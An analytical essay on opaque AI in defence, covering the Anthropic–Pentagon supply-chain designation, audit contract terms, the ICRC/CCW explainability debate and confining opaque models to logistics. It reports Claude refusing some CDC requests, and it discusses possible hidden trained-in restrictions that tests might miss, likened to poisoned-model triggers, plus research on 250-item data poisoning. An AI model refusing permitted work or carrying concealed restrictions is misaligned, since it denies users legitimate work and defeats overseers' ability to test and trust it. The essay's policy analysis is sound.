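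The reliability argument works better for weapons than for surveillance. Anthropic had a reliability concern about surveillance, because it feared that Claude might collect more information about Americans than a user intended. But it also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. This second argument is about what the law should allow, and an elected government has a stronger claim to decide that than a supplier does, though the supplier can still refuse the work.

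Even if Anthropic had accepted "all lawful uses", an autonomous weapon using Claude would still have needed testing and, in most cases, senior approval under Directive 3000.09. But the Pentagon can rewrite the directive on its own, as Trump ordered it to do in June, whereas it needs the supplier's agreement to change a contract.

### How opacity became a security argument

Michael argued for the designation in a four-page memo. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war, leaving the Pentagon with "a black box controlled by a hostile party".

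The evidence in court did not support the claim that Anthropic could interfere with a deployed model. Once Claude is running on Pentagon systems, Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down or see what users ask it. To change the model, the company has to train a new one, which the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test before anyone uses it. Government lawyers stopped defending the claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other black-box model.

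A narrower concern remained, that Anthropic could train a future version of Claude to avoid certain tasks and no engineer could find the change by reading the weights. Anthropic already trains Claude to follow a written set of principles and to refuse some tasks, such as helping to make biological weapons. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the appeal hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" and Judge Gregory Katsas was concerned that the model might not work as the government wanted.

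The D.C. Circuit upheld one of the designations on September 25 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), by two votes to one. The majority, Katsas and Rao, relied partly on occasions when Claude had refused government users' requests and on a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a critical defence system would "fail to engage".

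The past incidents are weak evidence for that fear. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's role in the military operation, but nobody at the company tried to stop it. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to the operation.

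The possibility of a hidden restriction in a future model is harder to dismiss, although Lin pointed out that the government had offered no evidence that its tests would miss one. Testers give Claude tasks like those the Pentagon plans to use it for, which should expose a restriction that affects those tasks. But they could miss a restriction that appeared only in an untested situation, much as ordinary tests can miss the hidden trigger in a "poisoned" classifier.

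The Pentagon cannot rule out a hidden restriction in Anthropic's models or in any other opaque model it buys. Unlike other suppliers, Anthropic had publicly announced its limits. That gave the Pentagon a reason to think the company might want to enforce them, although a saboteur would be unlikely to announce them beforehand.

Changing suppliers does not remove the problem. OpenAI took over business that Anthropic had lost. According to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and Claude's Split Personality*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed to prevent the same two uses through the company's own usage constraints instead of contractual protections. If OpenAI builds those constraints into its software, they too could stop a task that the Pentagon considers lawful, and the Pentagon might find them harder to inspect than a contract clause.

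### Why the two courts disagreed

Lin had ruled for Anthropic on August 27. The two courts considered different laws, so both rulings can stand.

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on defence purchasing | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Broadest act covered | To "otherwise subvert" a system | To "otherwise manipulate" a product |
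| Does the law require hostile intent? | Yes | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted | Largely to punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Struck down the designation | Upheld the designation |

The appeal depended on the meaning of "manipulate". The majority took it to mean arranging, operating or controlling something, whatever the motive, so training Claude to refuse tasks counted as manipulation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the word should take its meaning from the nearby terms in the law, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce". On her reading, Congress was concerned with deceptive and subversive acts, and a company that openly enforces its contract terms is not acting deceptively or subversively.

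The majority's reading could apply well beyond AI. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* suggests that the government could designate a software company merely because it can push updates or cut off customers who don't pay. CCIA, a technology industry association, makes a similar complaint in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

The courts also disagreed about motive. Lin found that Hegseth had retaliated against Anthropic for speech protected by the First Amendment. In his memo, Michael blamed the rising risk partly on the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The Pentagon's other conduct also did not suggest that it feared sabotage. Hegseth had considered treating Claude as essential to national security, and on March 4, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very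 close" to a deal.

The majority drew the opposite conclusion from the timeline, in a passage that Reason reproduces in *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI for years without losing Pentagon business, and the Pentagon acted only when negotiations failed. The dates alone cannot show which conclusion is right, because Amodei also publicly criticized the Pentagon's position in his final refusal.

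On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably agree, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings favourable to the executive (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). For now, the upheld designation keeps Claude out of Pentagon systems and bars contractors from using it in their work for the Pentagon.

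Both courts accepted that the Pentagon can choose its suppliers, and suppliers can turn down its terms. The dispute is about what else the Pentagon may do to a company that refuses. Henderson warned that a contractor would have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk being officially declared a security threat. In a brief to Lin's court, 38 people who work in AI argued that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about AI's risks. That would hurt the Pentagon too, since it depends on suppliers to admit where their models fail.

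### Reducing dependence on one supplier

Trump's June 2026 memorandum, NSPM-11, also addresses vendors' control over AI, contract termination and the use of multiple suppliers. Using multiple suppliers would weaken any one company's leverage over the Pentagon, because the Pentagon could drop a supplier without losing the ability to do the work.

But replacing one language model with another is harder than swapping two fuel pumps built to the same drawing. A headquarters may have written its instructions and procedures to suit one model, and another may not follow the same instructions correctly. Staff would have to test the replacement on each task, preferably before they needed it. If two suppliers had trained their models on much of the same data, the models might also share faults.

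The appeals court accepted that the Pentagon could make a "clean break" by replacing Claude everywhere at once, avoiding the delay and expense of reviewing its uses one system at a time. The exclusion therefore covers both a tool that sorts invoices and one that ranks targets, which Britain's JSP 936 would treat very differently.

### Contract terms for a model nobody can explain

A buyer that cannot get an explanation can still demand evidence of how a model behaves. Suppose a headquarters wants a language model to summarise intelligence reports. Its contract could include the following terms:

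- Test access lets the headquarters try the model on its own reports, both before it signs and throughout the contract. The supplier should not see these reports in advance, since it could train the model to do well on them and no others.
- Notice of changes obliges the supplier to announce every new version and keep the old one available until the headquarters has repeated its tests. The notice should also cover changes to any filters or standing instructions around the model, which can alter its answers without any retraining.
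- Logs record each input and output, with the version of the model that produced it. If a summary left out the fact that a building had become a school, investigators could see whether the original report had mentioned it.
- Data rights let the headquarters keep its logs and corrections, share them with allies and use them to test a rival's model. Without such rights it could become as dependent on its supplier as F-35 maintainers are on theirs.
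- A right to audit lets independent examiners see the supplier's training and test records, including a list of the tasks it has trained the model to refuse.

These terms are more useful together. If the headquarters tests both versions of the model on 3,000 reports, the old version might refuse to summarise six (0.2%) and the new version 45 (1.5%). The headquarters can reject the new version without knowing why it refuses more often. If most of the 45 reports concern surveillance, auditors can ask whether the supplier changed how it trains the model on that subject.

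The right to audit comes closest to addressing the appeals court's concern about hidden restrictions. But because the model is opaque, an audit could miss effects of training that the supplier neither intended nor noticed. A dishonest supplier could also withhold records, so the Pentagon would still need to run its own tests.

An AI system can keep logs without letting the supplier see military operations. Claude Gov already assigns a risk score to each prompt and records the score where Anthropic cannot see it.

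An audited list of refusals might have reduced the Pentagon's fear of hidden restrictions, though the two sides would still have disagreed about who decides on lawful uses. Lin found nothing in the record showing which less drastic measures the Pentagon had considered.

### What agencies find hard about buying AI

Many agencies lack the skills to get such terms into a contract and enforce them. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026) examined 13 purchases by the Pentagon and three civilian agencies. The 13 are not a representative sample, but officials at every agency GAO consulted reported the same six difficulties: finding experts, securing data rights, purchasing quickly, writing requirements, testing, and working out the cost.

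The Pentagon first funded Maven without well-defined requirements because it wanted the software as quickly as possible. As a result, officials at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over part of the programme, found that they could not hold suppliers to their weekly deliveries. They have been adding performance measures to later contracts. They also held a two-day meeting on data rights, but still wanted more training on the subject afterwards.

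The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had trouble with data rights too. It bought a model that assessed building damage from aerial images but had not secured the right to share the results with other federal agencies and the states. For another project, it saved time by using an existing contract, then found that it could not require the supplier to test the model after the award.

Agencies need experts to judge the tests as well as to write them into contracts. Officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs struggled to set criteria for choosing a supplier because they had too little technical help. The government's standards institute told GAO that no well-defined, universal tests exist because AI services vary so much. One remedy is to try several suppliers on small contracts before committing to larger ones, as Maven's managers did.

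Pressure to buy quickly can also weaken a contract. The $200 million agreements of July 2025 were of a type generally exempt from federal purchasing regulations. Such agreements can attract companies that don't usually work for the government, but GAO has found that they risk reducing accountability and transparency. But officials at Veterans Affairs said an ordinary contract could take two years to award.

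A buyer's budget limits what it can demand. The Army rejected one proposal for targeting software on its planned XM-30 combat vehicle that would have cost about $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year in licence fees for the fleet. A supplier that has to open its records and keep old versions running will probably charge for that too.

Agencies could at least copy contract terms that have worked elsewhere, but none of the four whose AI purchases GAO examined required staff to record what they had learned. FEMA's staff noticed that the damage model had difficulty distinguishing types of dwelling, and they expected it to do worse in regions unlike those in its training images. They told the supplier but kept no record for colleagues who might use the same contract. Officials told GAO that they had been working out on their own how to buy AI, and all four agencies agreed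 to start collecting lessons from their purchases.

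## The Red Cross proposal to ban weapons whose effects cannot be explained

A contract binds only the buyer and the supplier, and a government can rewrite its own policy. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation in Geneva that promotes the law of war, wants a treaty that would hold every state that joins it to the same limits. In 2021 the ICRC recommended a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained". The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* also proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people and strictly regulating all others.

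The 2021 wording concerns a weapon's effects rather than its model's outputs, so a weapon with an opaque model could still be allowed. For example, an officer might be able to explain that a drone will destroy most of the tanks in a valley and occasionally hit a tractor, without knowing why its neural network confuses tractors with tanks. The word "and" also makes it unclear whether a weapon is banned if it fails any one of the three tests or only if it fails all of them.

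The ICRC tightened both points in a position paper dated December 2025 (ICRC, 2026). The proposed ban now covers weapons whose "functioning and effects" people cannot sufficiently understand, predict "or" explain. The "or" means that a weapon failing any one of these tests would be banned, and "functioning" includes what happens inside the model. Read strictly, this would keep most neural networks out of autonomous weapons, but on a looser reading it would be enough to explain how engineers trained and tested the network, as it may be under the Pentagon's directive.

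### What a commander must know before an attack

The legal argument begins with the fact that the user of any autonomous weapon, unlike a soldier who picks a target with a rifle, doesn't know exactly what it will hit, where or when. The ICRC's speaker in SafeGround's *Stay In Command* (2025) asks how such a user can assess the risks to civilians.

The law of war requires that assessment under three rules. The rule of distinction allows attacks only on military targets and prohibits weapons whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the law requires. Proportionality depends on how much civilian harm the commander expects. The rule of precautions requires commanders to do everything feasible to verify targets and reduce civilian harm, and to call off an attack if the target turns out not to be military.

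Suppose a commander wants to send a tank-hunting drone into a valley for an hour. About 200 civilian vehicles are there. In trials under similar conditions, the drone attacked one civilian vehicle in every 1,000 it saw, so the commander can expect 0.2 wrongful attacks, or about one for every five such missions. Now suppose that 40 of the vehicles are tractors, and that the drone attacks one tractor in 50. The expected number is then

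$$160 \times 0.001 + 40 \times 0.02 = 0.96$$

or about one wrongful attack per mission. To judge the attack, the commander has to know what is in the valley and how the drone treats each kind of vehicle. The commander also needs to know how much a smaller search area would reduce the risk, and whether anyone can recall the drone.

This calculation does not depend on why the drone mistakes tractors for tanks. Speakers from Utrecht University made the legal version of this point at UN talks on autonomous weapons in September 2026, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). They accepted that the law of war contains no separate requirement of predictability, but argued that the existing rules already presuppose it, because commanders cannot take precautions or weigh proportionality unless they can foresee an attack's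 effects.

### Whether prediction is enough

Holland Michel's 2020 study for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, helps to clarify what these rules demand by distinguishing two kinds of predictability. Technical predictability is whether a system performs as well as it did in testing, and operational predictability is whether people can anticipate its individual actions. A drone that recognises tanks almost perfectly can still be hard to anticipate, because its actions depend on what it encounters. Understandability is a separate quality that depends on the training of the people involved as well as on the machine.

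A weapon can be explainable without being predictable, and the reverse is also true. Anyone can understand a landmine that explodes under pressure, but the soldier who lays it cannot foresee who will step on it five years later. Once engineers stop training an opaque neural network, it may behave consistently through thousands of trials on a desert range. The mine is harder than the network to reconcile with the duty to anticipate an attack's effects.

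This supports Wood's view that soldiers often need predictability more than explanations. But a drone's error rate in summer trials may not hold in a snowy valley. Unless engineers understand how the drone recognises tanks well enough to predict the effect of snow, they have to run new trials or keep it out of the valley.

An explanation is therefore one kind of evidence for a prediction, and a weapon whose effects cannot be explained can lawfully be used in fewer conditions. How much this limits its use depends on the war. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, argues that people can adequately understand a weapon's effects only if the weapon is predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. This argument is strongest when the enemy keeps creating conditions in which nobody has tested the weapon.

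Accurately predicting what a model will recognise may not settle whether an attack would be lawful. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops for a while and then returns to purely civilian use. A drone could identify the bus correctly and still attack civilians. The ICRC would therefore restrict autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. This would make a weapon's effects easier to foresee, even though its model would remain just as hard to explain.

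The ICRC also proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people, for a similar reason. It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which these weapons would not create a significant risk of attacks on civilians or on soldiers who are wounded or surrendering.

### Reviewing a weapon whose model changes

Lawyers normally review a weapon in a fixed form, but engineers may retrain its model after it has been approved. The UN talks have partly addressed this problem. Under GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December 2025 draft, states should review any modification with a significant impact on how a weapon identifies, selects or engages targets, or on its anticipated effects. Stop Killer Robots wanted to delete "significant" because it could excuse too many modifications from review. Britain preferred "material", which it said was more familiar in legal reviews, and the chair adopted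 that word in September. Ukraine defended a separate clause on modifications as a safeguard against misuse.

None of these adjectives helps a lawyer recognise an important change in an opaque model. Reviewers still have to rerun the old trials on each new version, and the results can mislead them. Suppose the approved drone attacked 12 of 2,000 civilian vehicles, none of them ambulances, and the retrained one attacks eight, including five of the 200 ambulances in the trials. Reviewers who saw only the total would think the new version was safer and miss a plainly material change.

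Small updates can also add up. If a new review is required only when an update raises the error rate by half a percentage point, five updates that each add 0.4 points will raise it by two points without triggering a review. If each update were compared with the version the lawyers approved instead of with the previous update, the second update would trigger a review.

A weapon that keeps learning during a mission leaves no time for any of this. The December draft would have states ensure that such a weapon cannot significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning. That would stop a drone from widening its own search area, but it may not stop the drone from changing what it classifies as a tank, since its instruction would still be "tanks in this valley". Disabling learning in the field is the simplest way to make sure the weapon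 in use is the one the lawyers reviewed.

### Predictability and explainability in the negotiating text

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. An expert group spent 2024 to 2026 drafting elements of a possible agreement. The table shows what happened to the draft's wording on explainability.

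| Version | Relevant wording |
|---|---|
| December 2025 draft | No use of a weapon if users cannot anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires; nothing on explainability |
| July 2026 draft | Keeps that prohibition and adds predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability |
| September 3 redraft | Adds clarification of what these terms require |
| Report adopted on September 4–5 | Drops all four terms |

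Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* records that some participants had asked in January 2026 for the missing language on predictability, traceability and reliability to be restored. The ICRC urged states to keep the July wording because it put the ban on indiscriminate attacks into practical terms.

States with different interests supported the terms. Mexico, Peru and Spain wanted all of them. Ukraine, which was fighting a war with large numbers of drones, said that requiring predictability and reliability was common sense. Australia wanted to require only that weapons be "adequately" predictable and explainable. Britain proposed that a weapon's performance, behaviour and outputs be explainable to the people who make decisions about its development and use, and wanted to drop "traceable" because it was too close in meaning to "explainable".

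The opposing argument was legal. In the United Nations transcript for September 3, the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, explained that some delegations did not regard terms such as explainability as agreed in the law of war, or think that states interpreted them the same way. This concern is reasonable, since engineers also disagree about what explainability means. Utrecht University's speakers had suggested writing the substance into other paragraphs, for example by having states keep operational logs good enough to reconstruct what a weapon did, which could preserve the substance even if the terms were dropped.

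When In den Bosch presented the adopted report, he described a requirement that the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances "can be understood", according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. In the September 3 redraft, he had chosen this phrase over one requiring states to ensure actual understanding, which he considered difficult to guarantee. This matters to operators because a state could argue that a weapon's effects "can be understood" from a manual, even if its operators have never read it.

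The report also affirms that complying with the law requires human control and judgment, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The December draft had listed ways to exercise that control, such as limiting the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. These limits would not require a person to approve each attack. Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the final text, which also lost its references to ethics and to the design and development of weapons.

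### What the main powers and the treaty's supporters want

The United States opposes binding rules, according to the Swiss broadcaster RTS, cited in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. In 2021 the US proposed a voluntary code of conduct instead, but the proposal won little support, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021). Yet the Pentagon's directive already requires weapons to use technologies that relevant personnel can explain.

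Russia told other states in September that existing law fully covers these weapons and that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions. It accepts that humans must control them but wants each state to decide how. It also argues that such weapons could reduce harm to civilians.

China's position is harder to classify. In 2021 Human Rights Watch counted it among 40 countries that wanted new law on autonomous weapons, but noted that China wanted to restrict only their use. A 2022 Chinese working paper described "unacceptable" autonomous weapons as lethal, free of human intervention throughout, impossible to stop, indiscriminate, and able to learn beyond what people expect. If a weapon must have all five features to be banned, adding an off switch would exempt it. In September 2026 China welcomed the expert group's report and asked for a mandate acceptable to everyone, but did not call for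 treaty negotiations.

Chinese military writers also have doubts about opaque AI. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), by Sam Bresnick of CSET, reviews dozens of Chinese-language journal articles on AI and warfare. The obstacles they describe include systems that commanders cannot trust or readily understand. The articles are not official policy, and their writers generally want to overcome these obstacles so that China can use more military AI. But the articles suggest that China has practical reasons to care about explainability, regardless of what it accepts in Geneva.

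By September, 76 states supported negotiating a treaty, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that on October 29, 163 countries voted for a UN General Assembly committee's resolution on these weapons. The ICRC describes the resolution as a call to negotiate an instrument. Turkey, by contrast, joined the consensus on the September report only on the understanding that the report created no new duties and did not require anyone to share source code or training data.

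### The November 2026 review conference

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama came to the conference with a proposal to start negotiations. But the CCW works by consensus, so one state can block what the other 127 want. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". On November 21, states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over two years.

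The expert group will also recommend whether the instrument should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement and said the path to a binding agreement was still open, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity and repeated its call to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons. States could restore explainability to the text, but any state that objected to it in September can do so again.

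Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as other states did for landmines and cluster munitions. They could then adopt the ICRC's wording in full without the consent of Russia or the United States. But the United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine or cluster munitions treaties, and if they also stayed out of a ban on weapons whose effects cannot be explained, it would not apply to their weapons.

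## The proposal to confine opaque models to logistics and maintenance

An armed force does not need a treaty to limit its own use of opaque models. It could adopt confinement and keep them to support work. The argument for this rule has three premises:

1. Armed forces owe people reasons for a decision when an error could cost lives or rights, and an opaque model cannot supply those reasons.
2. Errors in support work are cheap, and people soon notice and correct them.
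3. Armed forces can keep the models and their outputs within support work.

If all three conditions hold, an air force can use an opaque model to order fuel pumps and still refuse to let such a model choose targets.

No American, British or NATO rule requires confinement in full, but several proposals and practices include part of it. Rudin objects to opaque models for high-stakes decisions, which leaves room for them in low-stakes ones. The ICRC's proposed treaty would keep many opaque models out of autonomous weapons, though not out of software that recommends targets. Wood, Robbins and colleagues come close to the second premise in *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026). They write that AI in mission support, such as refuelling aircraft in flight, generally raises few ethical or legal problems, and that the main concern is whether the system works. They make an exception for software that plans flights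 without enough regard for civilian aircraft or people on the ground.

The Pentagon applies a loose form of this confinement on GenAI.mil, its portal for commercial chatbots. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* that when the Pentagon added a version of ChatGPT in August 2026, it described the chatbot as a tool for unclassified documents on planning, policy, logistics and administration.

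### Lives and rights outside combat

Whether a task is support or combat is only a rough guide to how much justification its decisions need. Confining opaque models to logistics and maintenance would forbid their use in dogfights between fighter jets, for example. Wood accepts this use because targeting mistakes are much less likely in that kind of fight. In DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials, AI pilots reliably outperformed humans in several respects, and some of their decisions were almost certainly opaque.

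Support work can affect people's rights. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* reports that some staff praise GenAI.mil for drafting award packages, which recommend soldiers for medals. A bad draft might keep someone from getting a medal, and a model that ranked soldiers for promotion could end someone's career. A soldier who missed a promotion would have a good claim to know why, even though the model did only office work.

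Supporters of confinement could also bar opaque models from personnel decisions. The rule would then depend on what people stand to lose from an error, and it would have to bar the models from much of logistics too.

### What an error in supply can cost

An opaque model used only for logistics can still determine which units are able to fight. For example, a division might have 150,000 litres of fuel for two brigades. The first needs 80,000 litres for the next day's attack and the second needs 100,000, but the model predicts that the second will need only 70,000. Planners send each brigade the predicted amount, and the second runs out before it reaches its objective. A correct forecast would have shown that the division was 30,000 litres short, and the commander could have delayed the attack or used only one brigade.

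Errors in readiness estimates can do similar damage. Suppose a squadron has 20 aircraft and a mission needs 14. If each aircraft has an 80% chance of being fit to fly, independently of the others, the squadron has about a 91% chance of having enough. If the model overestimated and the true figure is 70%, that chance falls to about 61%. A maintenance office would consider an error of ten percentage points minor, even though it could ruin a plan that relied on the estimate.

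Errors can also take months to correct after someone notices them. A base might use 15 pumps a month while its software predicts 10, and its supplier might take nine months to deliver. Even if clerks spotted the shortage after a month and changed the order at once, the base would run short by another 45 pumps before the larger deliveries started.

According to *From Reliability to Fit*, a US Army War College publication, when software describes the present state of targeting, maintenance or logistics, people can base their trust on things like the origin and quality of its data and how well it has performed elsewhere. This evidence helps least when the software produces plans or predictions. A quartermaster can check a stock count by visiting the warehouse, but can't check a forecast of tomorrow's fuel consumption in advance. Confining opaque models to logistics and maintenance would permit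 both outputs, because both belong to logistics.

A maintenance model's past performance is also a less reliable guide to its future performance in war. Wood and colleagues point out that enemies change conditions in ways the model's training data doesn't cover, so it may need retraining during a campaign. In a war of attrition, commanders may want only basic repairs on vehicles they expect to lose soon, whereas a model trained in peacetime may keep recommending full repairs. The training data may also lack the worst failures, because a crash can destroy both the aircraft and its sensor records, leaving the model to learn mostly from machines that survived.

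### Where GenAI.mil and Maven cross the line

General-purpose models make the third premise hard to satisfy. GenAI.mil gives more than three million service members, civilian staff and contractors access to Google's Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok. More than two million people used it in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). According to BGR, users like it for memos and slides, but it can reportedly analyse drone footage too. People can therefore use the same account for both clerical work and intelligence analysis.

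Secrecy rules provide some separation. The three chatbots are cleared only for sensitive but unclassified data, which keeps classified intelligence off the portal. But this limit depends on who may see the data, and it can change without any decision about combat. *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, wants to take GenAI.mil to higher classification levels. By July its users had built more than 100,000 custom agents, and probably no one knows what they all do.

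Even office work can have serious consequences. Pentagon officials have boasted of using GenAI.mil to write reports to Congress (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*). Congress relies on such reports to learn, for example, when the Pentagon has waived the senior review of an autonomous weapon. A chatbot's mistake in one of them could mislead the people who are supposed to oversee combat systems.

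Wood and colleagues accept some language models for office work but distrust others. They have few concerns about GAMECHANGER, a Pentagon tool that searches the department's policy documents, because it mainly finds documents and writes little. They consider general-purpose chatbots "highly risky" even for routine tasks. A chatbot may replace a legal term with an everyday near-synonym that has a different legal meaning. Attackers can also plant false material on the internet for developers to collect as training data, and research Wood and colleagues cite found that 250 poisoned items can be enough to compromise a model.

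The Pentagon is moving GAMECHANGER onto GenAI.mil, according to Executive Gov's *Cameron Stanley*. The tool may stay as narrow as before, but its users will find it next to chatbots that can also write policy memos.

Maven is spreading in the opposite direction, from combat into support. Executive Gov reports that Stanley listed logistics, supply chains, readiness and budgeting among its new uses. Maven has also replaced "six, eight, ten" older data systems, according to Croxton (2026) in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*. The military has a sound reason for this expansion. American forces struck 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days, and Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, quotes Stanley asking whether supply chains could sustain that pace for months or years. Stanley wants to connect logistics data all the way back to procurement to prepare for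 fights of 90, 120 or 180 days.

The connection also means that a supply error could affect an attack. One part of Maven, the "AI Asset Tasking Recommender", proposes which aircraft or launcher and which munition to use on each target, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. If it drew on a stock forecast that wrongly showed a shortage of small precision bombs, it might propose larger ones, and more civilians could die. The proposal would still allow an opaque model to make that forecast, because it would count as logistics.

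### Wood's challenge, and some replies

The proposal to confine opaque models to logistics and maintenance assumes that they are dangerous in combat because they lack explanations. Wood disputes this in a 2024 paper. When a weapon operates unsupervised, Wood argues, explanations have "zero value" during the mission because nobody is there to read them. Explanations given beforehand are little better. Engineers would have to describe how the weapon would respond to every combination of angle, light and temperature, and the list would either be too long to use or omit the combination that occurs.

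Wood expects explanations to create false confidence when a person supervises the system. Someone who has trained on one system may feel able to operate another because both give reasons, even though the two behave differently. Commanders may check only that a system gives explanations, and cut the training that would have revealed how it behaves. Wood compares an opaque system to a combat dog. The handler cannot read the dog's mind but has worked with it long enough to predict when it will misbehave, and can do so better than an animal psychologist who has never met it.

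If Wood is right, confining opaque models to logistics addresses the wrong problem. The danger would come from people who do not know how their system behaves, and many of them work in logistics. GenAI.mil offers millions of people a choice of chatbots from different companies, and few of those people can have anything like a dog handler's experience with the one they use. Moving an opaque model from targeting to logistics would not give its users that experience.

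Pfaff (2026), in a monograph on military trust in AI, would also look beyond the model and judge how well people, data, models, interfaces and institutions together fit the environment they operate in. By that standard, a supply system that works in a peacetime depot would need a new assessment before a besieged brigade relied on it.

The comparison with dogs has limits. Unlike a dog, a model can change overnight through a software update, which can make its handler's experience out of date. A model can also have a thousand copies that all make the same mistake on the same day.

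Wood's argument about users is also strongest in combat, where they have only seconds to act. A logistics planner may have days to compare an explanation with stock records. Explanations could therefore be more useful in logistics, where the proposal would no longer require them, than in combat.

An experiment by Laszlo Pokorny, reported in 2026, is one of the few to test explanations on military logisticians. He built a prototype that predicted logistics risks from World Bank data, American defence contracts and records of armed conflict. Its predictions were right 83.3% of the time. The 135 participants came from France, India, Japan and the United States. They worked in a permissive, degraded or contested setting and saw Shapley values, counterfactuals or confidence intervals, which show the range of uncertainty in a prediction.

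The setting affected how well people matched their trust to the system's reliability far more than the type of explanation did, accounting for about 52% of the variation that other factors left unexplained. Shapley values worked best in contested settings and counterfactuals in permissive ones. In a 12-week field study with 45 people, trust grew fastest with counterfactuals, although more trust is desirable only if the system is reliable enough to justify it.

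Pokorny's results suggest that an explanation chosen for a quiet depot may serve people badly under attack. They do not refute Wood, because the experiment compared three aids with one another but not with having no aid. The data also described whole countries and contracts, not supplies on the scale of one brigade's fuel.

*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) tested explanations of a weekly forecasting model, which is closer to the daily work of a supply depot. It measured how often judges could predict whether a forecast would rise, fall or stay about the same when its inputs changed. Their accuracy was 53.3% with Shapley values alone and 57.9% when a written explanation was added, a difference that could be due to chance. The judges remained extremely confident in their wrong answers. This supports Wood's warning about false confidence, but the Israeli targeting experiment that Schneier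 reproduced is evidence against it, because explanations there led to more thoughtful evaluation. An armed force should probably test an explanation on its own staff before relying on it to approve a system.

### Four questions to ask instead

Asking four questions about a model's output is a better way to judge the harm it can do than looking at which department uses it.

The first question should be whether people can reverse an error before it does serious harm. Stadelmann (2026), a computer scientist in Zurich, singles out military uses of AI because some military decisions cannot be undone and may permanently affect lives and equipment. The time a correction takes also matters, as the nine-month wait for pumps shows.

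When results come quickly, as they do in maintenance, they can partly replace an explanation, but they also have to be clear. It is hard to judge a fuel forecast from a lost battle, because the enemy, the weather and the commander all affected the outcome.

A model's good record is less likely to last if an enemy has a strong incentive to interfere. An enemy would gain little from corrupting a forecast of demand for office paper, but would go to great trouble to have shells delivered to the wrong place. If the model is opaque, staff may be unable to tell an attack from an ordinary mistake.

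Finally, someone has to trace where the output goes. A harmless forecast can become dangerous when another office uses it for a decision the model's designers never considered. The table applies the four questions to three examples.

| | Spare-parts forecast in peacetime | Decision to ground or fly an aircraft | Ammunition allocation in combat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can people reverse an error? | Usually, but deliveries may take months | They can reverse a grounding but not a crash | Rarely in time |
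| How quick and clear is feedback? | Monthly and fairly clear | Inspection tests a grounding, but a safe flight proves little | Slow and confused with other causes |
| How much would an enemy gain by interfering? | Little | A lot, if it grounded a fleet | A great deal |
| Where does the output go next? | Purchase orders, sometimes readiness estimates | Pilots and mission plans | Units in combat |
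| Is an opaque model acceptable? | Yes, with checks on later uses | To recommend grounding, but not to clear a flight | Not for deciding who gets what |

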